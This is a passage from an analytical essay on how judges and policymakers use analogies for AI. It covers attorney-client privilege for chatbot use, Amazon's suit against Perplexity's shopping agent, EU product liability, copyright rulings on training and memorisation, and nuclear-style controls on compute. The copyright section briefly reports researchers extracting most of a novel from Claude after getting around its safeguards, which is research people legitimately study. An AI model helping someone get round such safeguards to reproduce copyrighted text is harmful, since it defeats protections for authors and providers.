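Sohyon Warner sued her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The employer demanded that she hand over everything about her use of AI. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) denied the demand because it came too late, and gave as a second reason that chatbots "are tools, not persons".

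Most of the difference in outcome comes from the rules, although the judges also seem to disagree about what a chatbot is. Rakoff wrote that Heppner had "shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". Telling a secret to any outsider normally ends attorney-client privilege, but work product loses its protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* points out that the civil rule on work product expressly covers what a party prepares, which made Warner's claim easy. Heppner's was a criminal case in New York, where the federal appeals court had described the doctrine as protecting material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". This explains why Warner kept her notes private even though she had no lawyer, while Heppner, who had several, did not. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026)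 concludes that neither judge changed the law.

The comparison did matter to one part of Rakoff's reasoning, confidentiality. Commentators have offered at least three other comparisons. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* likens Heppner's chats to Google searches, which are not privileged either. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege too. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company that serves courts, prefer a comparison with a word processor that stores documents online.

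Rakoff anticipated the comparison with a word processor. He answered that using one isn't privileged in itself, and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which nobody can have with Claude. That is true, but the comparison is about whether a client gives up the privilege by drafting a letter to a lawyer on a word processor, and lawyers generally assume that the client does not.

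Rakoff's stronger reason was Anthropic's privacy policy, which let the company train its models on what users typed and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, but accept that ordinary online services have similar disclosure terms, which have not destroyed confidentiality. They think training is different. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages from their training data, and in January 2026 one team reported extracting large parts of copyrighted books from several companies' models. A distinctive fact that a client types into a chatbot could in theory turn up in an answer to someone else.

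The risk is small, as Langan and colleagues concede, but it identifies a feature that matters to the rule. It also has little to do with whether Claude is a person or a tool. It depends on whether the company trains on the conversation, which some users can switch off and some business contracts forbid. On that approach, two people using the same chatbot under different settings could get different answers, and that seems right. (In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court similarly refused to assume that people who store location records with Google have given up their privacy, although the rule there concerned police searches.)

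Rakoff also suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because it might then have worked like a trained professional helping a lawyer. He was referring to a 1961 decision that extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, much as an interpreter would. So whether the privilege covers a client's use of a chatbot might depend on whether a lawyer told the client to use it. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect lawyers' work with their clients, but it disadvantages people who don't know they should ask their lawyer first.

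Later decisions have mostly favoured confidentiality, at least for work product. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in March 2026, a Colorado federal court accepted that using AI "technically" discloses information to a third party, but found it very unlikely that an opponent would obtain that information. It still made the plaintiff name the chatbot so that the defendant could check what had happened to its own confidential documents. The ruling is the most careful of the group because it applies the test for losing protection directly, without trying to decide what a chatbot is. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) reports that courts in Texas and New York also protected litigants' chats, within two days of each other, in early June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) adds that the Texas judge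 read the conversations in private before deciding. These are all trial court decisions, so the disagreement is not yet settled.

### Visitor or intruder

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon did not want such assistants in its customers' accounts, so it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that the Supreme Court narrowed in *Van Buren*. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August.

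Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that no browser shops by itself, and that Perplexity had advertised the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the appeals court looked at how the assistant works instead of choosing between the two comparisons. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

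Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to collect Facebook users' data after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had consented. In Amazon's case, the court said that cases about older technologies offered no "perfect analogue". It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals, and followed the principle that judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Other claims, such as trespass, remain open.

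The result fits the purpose of the anti-hacking law well. Someone who logs in to their own account to buy socks has not broken into anything, even if a program clicks the buttons for them.

Part of the court's reasoning is weaker. The court stressed that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and cited a definition under which the statute applies to individuals and corporations. But Amazon had sued Perplexity, which is a corporation. The court decided the case on the ground that Perplexity's computers did not connect to Amazon's, which engineers can easily change. A JOLT Digest comment points out that AI agents increasingly run on the provider's machines instead of the user's. If Perplexity moved the assistant to its own servers, the same customer could order the same socks with the same permission, and Perplexity might be liable. The law's purpose gives no reason for liability to depend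 so heavily on where the software runs.

Copyright courts have also struggled to decide who is acting when a machine does the work. Internet Cases, a law blog, interprets *Aereo* to mean that a company can count as the one acting if it built its system to produce the infringing result, even when a customer starts the process. According to the blog, Perplexity is closer to an internet provider whose equipment copies files automatically. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look closely at how much each provider helps its users, and that a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will count as the one acting. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

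The court noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. That moves the dispute from Perplexity to its users, most of whom probably haven't read the terms. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has returned to the trial judge.

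### Changing the definition

Sometimes a judge can't avoid a label because the legislature put it in the statute. An American law restricts telephone calls that use an artificial or prerecorded "voice". A person named Risher received recruiting texts from a chatbot called Mya and argued that the chatbot had a voice in a metaphorical sense and that Congress had wanted to stop this sort of mass messaging. The judge found the argument "not frivolous" but held that people do not ordinarily call text messages voices, according to Manatt's *Chatbot Not a Voice for TCPA Purposes*. Bourquin had reasoned the same way about wagons. As in 1917, the legislature can extend the law by adding a word to the statute.

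The European Union has done this for product liability. Its 1985 directive made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even without proof of carelessness. It defined products as movable goods and added electricity by name because it was unclear whether electricity was a good. Software raised the same doubt for decades. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 adds software to the definition, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems and online software. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025 that Congress also define AI systems as products.

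The directive is a middle course between extending general law and writing a code for AI. It keeps the old idea that a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but changes the rules that fit software poorly. A court must consider a product's ability to go on learning after its release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update or the lack of one. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. These presumptions help with a case that Dickinson admitted was hard for existing doctrine, the self-driving car that swerves for no reason anyone can identify.

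The new definition does not settle everything in Garcia's case, because under the preamble information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court had rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper, which had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. If a chatbot gives the same advice, its maker will call the advice information, and the injured user will say that the software malfunctioned. The user probably has the better argument, because the chatbot generated the advice itself, while the newspaper only printed an author's words. But judges will have to decide the question, much as American judges did in the mushroom case.

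The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. It would not have compensated Walters for a false accusation, Moffatt for an expensive ticket or Mobley for rejected job applications. The European Commission had proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people in that position. They would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European wrongly rejected by a hiring program therefore depends on discrimination and data protection law, and on whatever help with proof national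 courts allow.

### How much the labels decided

Courts did best in cases about who is responsible for a statement or a decision. The judges in *Moffatt*, *Mobley* and *Walters* could ask who had relied on whom, who had delegated which task, and what harm had followed, and none of the answers depended on what AI is.

In other cases, a label took the place of a reason. Judges called an AI system a tool in both *Warner* and *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* similarly called the chatbot part of a website. The rulings protected a user in *Warner* and a developer in *Perplexity*, and made a company pay in *Moffatt*. All three outcomes are defensible, but for reasons specific to work product, hacking and negligence. Labels are most likely to cause trouble in *Perplexity*, where the result could be reversed if the software ran somewhere else, and in *Heppner*, where calling Claude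 a third party drew attention away from the settings that determined who might see the conversation. Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech remains the largest open question, and Conway's request that the company explain its comparison was a better start than either side's list of precedents.

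## Copyright: is training a model like reading or like copying?

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled two days apart on whether an AI company may train a language model on copyrighted books without permission. William Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt. Each judge ruled for the company in his case on training, although Chhabria wrote that most such training is probably illegal.

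Training involves copying, because a developer has to put the books into a dataset before a model can learn from them. The companies therefore relied on fair use, the American defence that excuses some copying. Judges weigh four factors: what the copier used the work for, what kind of work it is (a novel gets more protection than computer code), how much the copier took, and how the copying affects the market for the work. On the first factor, they favour "transformative" uses, which add a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Quoting a paragraph of a novel in a review does well on most of these factors, while posting the whole novel on a website does badly.

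### Schoolchildren and a flood of books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors predicted that training language models would lead to an explosion of books competing with theirs. Judge Alsup assumed that they were right but held that this made no difference. He compared their complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competing books. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition. He therefore found that the fair-use factor concerning market effects favoured Anthropic.

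The authors themselves had compared training a model to training a person to read and write, and argued that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because nobody has to pay an author each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing.

Thirteen authors, among them Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Chhabria answered Alsup that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. In his view, Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably still sell, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not. AI novels would not hurt Agatha Christie's sales much, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Chhabria called this harm market dilution and expected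 authors to win many future cases on that ground.

Chhabria had also considered the comparison with reading under the first factor. Law professors supporting the authors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's purpose was the same as any reader's and not transformative. Chhabria disagreed. A model guesses a missing word, adjusts itself according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. Meta had also made a tool that could help anyone write, whereas a teacher who copies a book for a student helps one person. The scale of the technology therefore favoured Meta under the first factor, although it counted against the company under the fourth.

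Commentators mostly judged the comparison with schoolchildren by whether they liked the outcome. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* agreed that a model learns from past works as people do. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* called the comparison absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise.

Scale is a real difference, but it doesn't show that competition from new books is a harm copyright should prevent. Photography took much work from portrait painters without infringing anyone's rights. Chhabria's better argument is that a model competes more effectively *because* the company copied authors' expression. He said courts should compare the market with what it would be if companies trained models only on other material. If a model trained on out-of-copyright books could produce just as many saleable romances, copying newer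 books did little damage.

### Why both companies won

The judges agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Both found training highly transformative, noted that the models did not give users any meaningful part of the authors' books, and refused to count lost licence fees for training as harm. Chhabria explained that counting those fees would be circular, since anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, and the question is whether the copier had to pay.

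Only the dilution argument remained, and Meta won on it because the authors had barely made it. Meta's expert reported that releasing its language model Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors offered little in reply except reports of AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". They did not show that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with theirs, how many sales they had lost, or how much of the harm came from training on copyrighted work. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors, who had "made the wrong arguments".

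So Chhabria decided *Kadrey* on the evidence. In *Bartz*, once Alsup had decided that a model's output was like the writing of well-taught schoolchildren, he didn't need evidence of how many books it would displace. He could have reached the same result by saying that competition from works that copy nothing is never a harm under copyright law. He and Chhabria really disagree about that claim, which would have been easier to dispute than a remark about schoolchildren.

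### The pirated books

Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated books and meant to keep them indefinitely, including any it decided not to use for training. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw the paper away. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use, because each digital copy merely replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for. He held that the pirated library was not fair use, and wrote that the Copyright Act has no "carveout" for AI companies. This is consistent with his comparison to human readers, since a person's freedom to learn from a book doesn't entitle them to steal it.

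Chhabria thought a court should judge a download by its ultimate purpose. For example, a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries would almost certainly be protected. The disagreement is partly due to different facts, since the evidence suggested that Meta downloaded its copies for training, whereas Anthropic wanted a permanent library for any use that might come up. Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated books on to other people while downloading them.

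Anthropic then faced a trial over its library. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, and the case came to cover nearly half a million books, so Anthropic could in theory have owed over $70 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. But Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. Anthropic paid to settle the claim that it had kept pirated books, which did not depend on whether training is like reading or copying. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review his analogy.

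### "An ordinary copyright case"

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training concerned an older kind of AI. Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short summaries called headnotes to judges' opinions. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions. To train it, a contractor prepared about 25,000 memos that paired questions with good and bad answers, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

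In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, declined to decide the fair use question without a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind, as the ABA Journal reports, and ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

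ROSS's users saw only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. A law student who learned from headnotes and later pointed clients to the right opinions would owe Westlaw nothing, so if training were simply like reading, ROSS should have had a good defence. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, observes that the court gave less weight to the model than to its purpose.

It is uncertain how much this decision matters for chatbots. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had also pointed out that headnotes are less creative than novels and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner. Rights holders are more hopeful, and Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning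 to apply to generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading is much broader than the holding Montgomery-Reeves announced at the start of her opinion. If other courts adopt it, they will count lost licensing fees, which both California judges refused to do.

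### Does a model contain the books?

Artists who sued the makers of image generators in 2023 called one of them, Stable Diffusion, a "21st-century collage tool". Defenders of these programs compare them to an art student who studies thousands of paintings and then paints something new. The two comparisons imply different answers to the factual question of whether a finished model still contains the works it was trained on.

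A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and adjusting the weights after each prediction. Although this doesn't store the text as a file, if a passage appears often in the training data, the adjustments can make each of its words the most likely to follow the words before it. The model may then produce the rest of the passage when a user types the opening.

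A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this in 2025 by giving models 50 tokens from a book and calculating the chance that the next 50 would match the book exactly. With the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they tested, the chance was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the Meta case. This is consistent with the evidence in his lawsuit, where neither side's expert could get Meta's models to reproduce more than 50 tokens at a time from the plaintiffs' books.

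In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported similar tests on commercial models. They recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly 96% after they got around its safeguards. The plaintiffs before Alsup had not disputed that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from users. He relied on this, and said that he would have had a different case if they had disputed it. The study suggests that the plaintiffs conceded too much. It probably doesn't prove much harm to sales, since few people would go to such trouble to read a novel they can borrow from a library.

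Image generators memorise too, but apparently less. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, tried to reproduce each one 500 times, and obtained about a hundred near-copies. A collage tool should have reproduced far more. Comparing a model to an art student also has limits, because a student could not recite a novel.

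In November 2025 two European courts ruled on whether a model is a copy. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability was distributing in Britain. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model was not one because its weights had never stored Getty's pictures, which Getty did not dispute. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal.

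A week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT repeated the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI said that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. The court held that because users could retrieve the lyrics, the models contained copies of them, even if only as probabilities. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

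These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had seen the model output the lyrics and Smith had no comparable evidence about Getty's pictures. The Munich view is more convincing for texts that a user can recover. An MP3 file is a copy of a song, even though it too contains only numbers from which a machine can reconstruct the sound. But on this view, the same model might be a copy of *Harry Potter* and not of *Sandman Slim*. Courts would have to test individual works, and neither the collage analogy nor the art student analogy suggests doing that.

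### Would a statute do better?

Chhabria thought that AI companies would find a way to pay for books if they need them as badly as they say. His account of Meta's attempts to license books suggests that paying for them may be difficult. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for training, and no organisation could license their books collectively. Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate library already had most of the books on offer from certain publishers.

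Congress could solve that problem by letting developers train on any published book for a set fee, much as it lets cable companies relay broadcasts under the licence that Aereo could not get. The Mass Law Blog suggests that collective or compulsory licensing might deal with dilution better than separate lawsuits. Dilution harms writers as a group, so a novelist would struggle to prove that AI romances had cost her any particular sale, but a fee would not require that proof.

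Someone would still have to set fees for works of very different value, and a compulsory licence would take away an author's right to refuse. A statute may also be out of date by the time the next dispute arises. A 2019 European directive lets companies copy works for "text and data mining" unless the owner objects, but its drafters were not thinking of chatbots that reproduce song lyrics. The Munich court had to decide whether the exception covered memorised lyrics, and held that it did not. A copyright licence also would not settle the privacy claims over the same data that Solow-Niederman describes.

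The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Courts can probably decide piracy and memorisation claims case by case, because both depend on what a company did with particular books. Dilution is better suited to legislation. It raises the question of whether writers should share in the profits of a technology that learned from their work and now competes with them. The answer depends mainly on who should bear the cost of progress, and comparing the technology to a schoolchild doesn't settle that.

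## Nuclear weapons as a model for international AI rules

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want to copy the whole system of nuclear controls, with treaties, inspectors and limits on who may have the materials. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligent AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A few weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea.

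Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies that examine nuclear history or policy to give advice about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 such studies, which cover four problems: how societies first tried to control a powerful technology, how rival powers behave, what international institutions and treaties can do, and how a country keeps its own industry safe.

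Hatz concludes that even where the technologies differ, the comparison is useful because it provides a vocabulary, a warning and a source of bold ideas. Stafford and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. They found that safety work can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner.

The method somewhat favours this conclusion, because Hatz left out papers that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations. Most of the remaining authors presumably thought nuclear history was worth studying. None of the three uses justifies copying the IAEA, which requires AI to resemble nuclear material in the ways that make inspection work.

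### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check. The checking is mostly bookkeeping. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare these with what they can count, weigh and sample. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

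At the end of each period, inspectors work out how much material is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 519.5 kg, the difference may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. If they find 510 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. (The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, but the IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacture.) Inspectors try to detect such a loss early enough for other governments to react.

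Even this system has serious weaknesses. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could hide 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts also omit any material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA then sought wider access, and its inspectors now wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium.

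Inspectors also need permission to enter. In September 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran and carried out only one inspection there in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

### Chips and data centres

The specialised chips that developers use to train AI models are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical, countable and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries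 mine, although China is working hard to build its own supply chain.

But chips are harder to find once they have left the factory. As Hatz notes, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips give off no detectable radiation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that it shows how poorly chips are tracked. Governments could require manufacturers to register every new chip, but companies have already sold millions of unregistered ones.

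Large data centres are relatively easy to find, because they use as much electricity as a town and satellites can photograph them, but it is harder to tell what they are used for. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it is good evidence of a weapons programme. An inspector who finds a hall full of chips can't tell by looking at them whether they are training a dangerous model or answering everyday questions.

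Mauricio Baker studied how verification had worked under three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation is considerable because someone has to invent affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing companies' secrets, and governments have to start with a partial inspection system that they can expand quickly if they later agree to do so.

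Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give its training records to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. This would be a real equivalent of nuclear material accounting, but it requires chips that record fingerprints and developers willing to share their training records.

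That willingness is in doubt. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Governments would guard the secrets of a military AI project even more closely. In a history of American nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, Jeffrey Ding found that more complex safety technologies took more trust to share, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

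### A significant quantity of computation

Some AI laws already contain a number that resembles the 8 kg figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

These numbers correspond to something an inspector could notice. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, manages about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in real training. At that speed, 29,000 chips take about 100 days to reach California's threshold:

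29,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Newer chips need less time, but a training run of that size is still hard to carry out in a basement.

A computation threshold goes out of date faster than a plutonium threshold. Better design can reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but physics limits how far. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using one-eighth of the computation. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell as quickly, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 1 kg in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the computation threshold to avoid missing dangerous models,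 and would soon have to examine a great many harmless ones.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, which is roughly how both laws use it. It would be a poor basis for a treaty that banned everything above the threshold and ignored everything below it, because amending a treaty usually takes years and the threshold would need to change faster than that.

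### Weights that anyone can copy

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly after an AI model has been trained. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on up to 16,000 H100 chips. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Meta published them in July 2024, and a compressed version runs on a single server with eight chips.

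A theft of 10 kg of plutonium shows up in the owner's accounts as 10 kg missing. When someone copies a model's weights, the owner still has them, so the inspectors' formula gives zero even though the thief has a working model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Those controls would still be useful. A thief with eight chips can run one copy of the model, while a company with a large data centre can run thousands at once. Limits on hardware could also slow down whoever wants to train the next, more capable model. But they do little to stop people from obtaining a model once it has been trained. For that, governments would have to rely on computer security and on persuading developers not to publish their models, neither of which has much to do with the IAEA's methods.

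### What the Baruch Plan teaches

In 1946, before the IAEA existed, an American committee proposed a much more ambitious international authority, which would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. The committee reported that inspectors alone could never keep atomic energy peaceful, because a plant that made fuel could also help make bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on behalf of the United States, with punishments for cheating that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It rejected the plan and tested its own weapon in 1949.

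Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose 2021 study Hatz discusses at length, emphasise that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb, an idea that would normally have sounded naive. Zaidi and Dafoe blame its failure on growing hostility between the powers, fears about sovereignty, American domestic politics and too much secrecy, which damaged both trust and the quality of the government's deliberations.

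Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, draw the narrower lesson that China or any other rival will probably reject an AI treaty that locks in someone else's lead. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the NPT, which succeeded only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

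Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from building a bomb. If they are right, fairer terms would not have saved the Baruch Plan, and the case offers fewer lessons about drafting agreements than it seems to. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that it is a single example. Still, the advice about fairness doesn't depend on AI resembling plutonium. It raises a concern about chip controls, because a system in which the United States and its allies decide who may buy advanced chips looks much like the arrangement the Soviet Union turned down.

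Supporters of such controls have tried to answer this by copying the other half of the nuclear bargain, under which countries that gave up weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to non-members. The offer may attract countries with no AI industry, but it is less clear what China would gain from it.

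### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI version of mutual assured destruction, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither had a reason to attack. In the AI version, a country close to building a superintelligence and dominating everyone else could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missile strikes on its data centres. They think this threat already exists and want governments to make it more predictable, for example by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

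Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from using a weapon they already have, and it works if nobody attacks, whereas the AI version discourages them from building something and works only if others are ready to attack first. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons effort, which was part of the programme that inspectors failed to notice until 1991. A country that expected attacks on its data centres might likewise bury them or spread them out.

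Rivals would also need to know when to act. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but nothing comparable reveals a breakthrough in training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors and officials with a model close to the best American ones. Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem" that could lead a government to attack because of a false alarm or miss the moment to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence was still the best option available. They may be right that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it. But mutual assured destruction was stable largely because both sides could see roughly how their capabilities compared, and AI rivals cannot yet do that.

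Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the whole nuclear analogy, arguing that non-proliferation is the wrong goal for AI because it is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. That seems right about AI in general, but it is less convincing about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since a government can restrict that model without restricting other AI.

### The internet, encryption and genetic engineering

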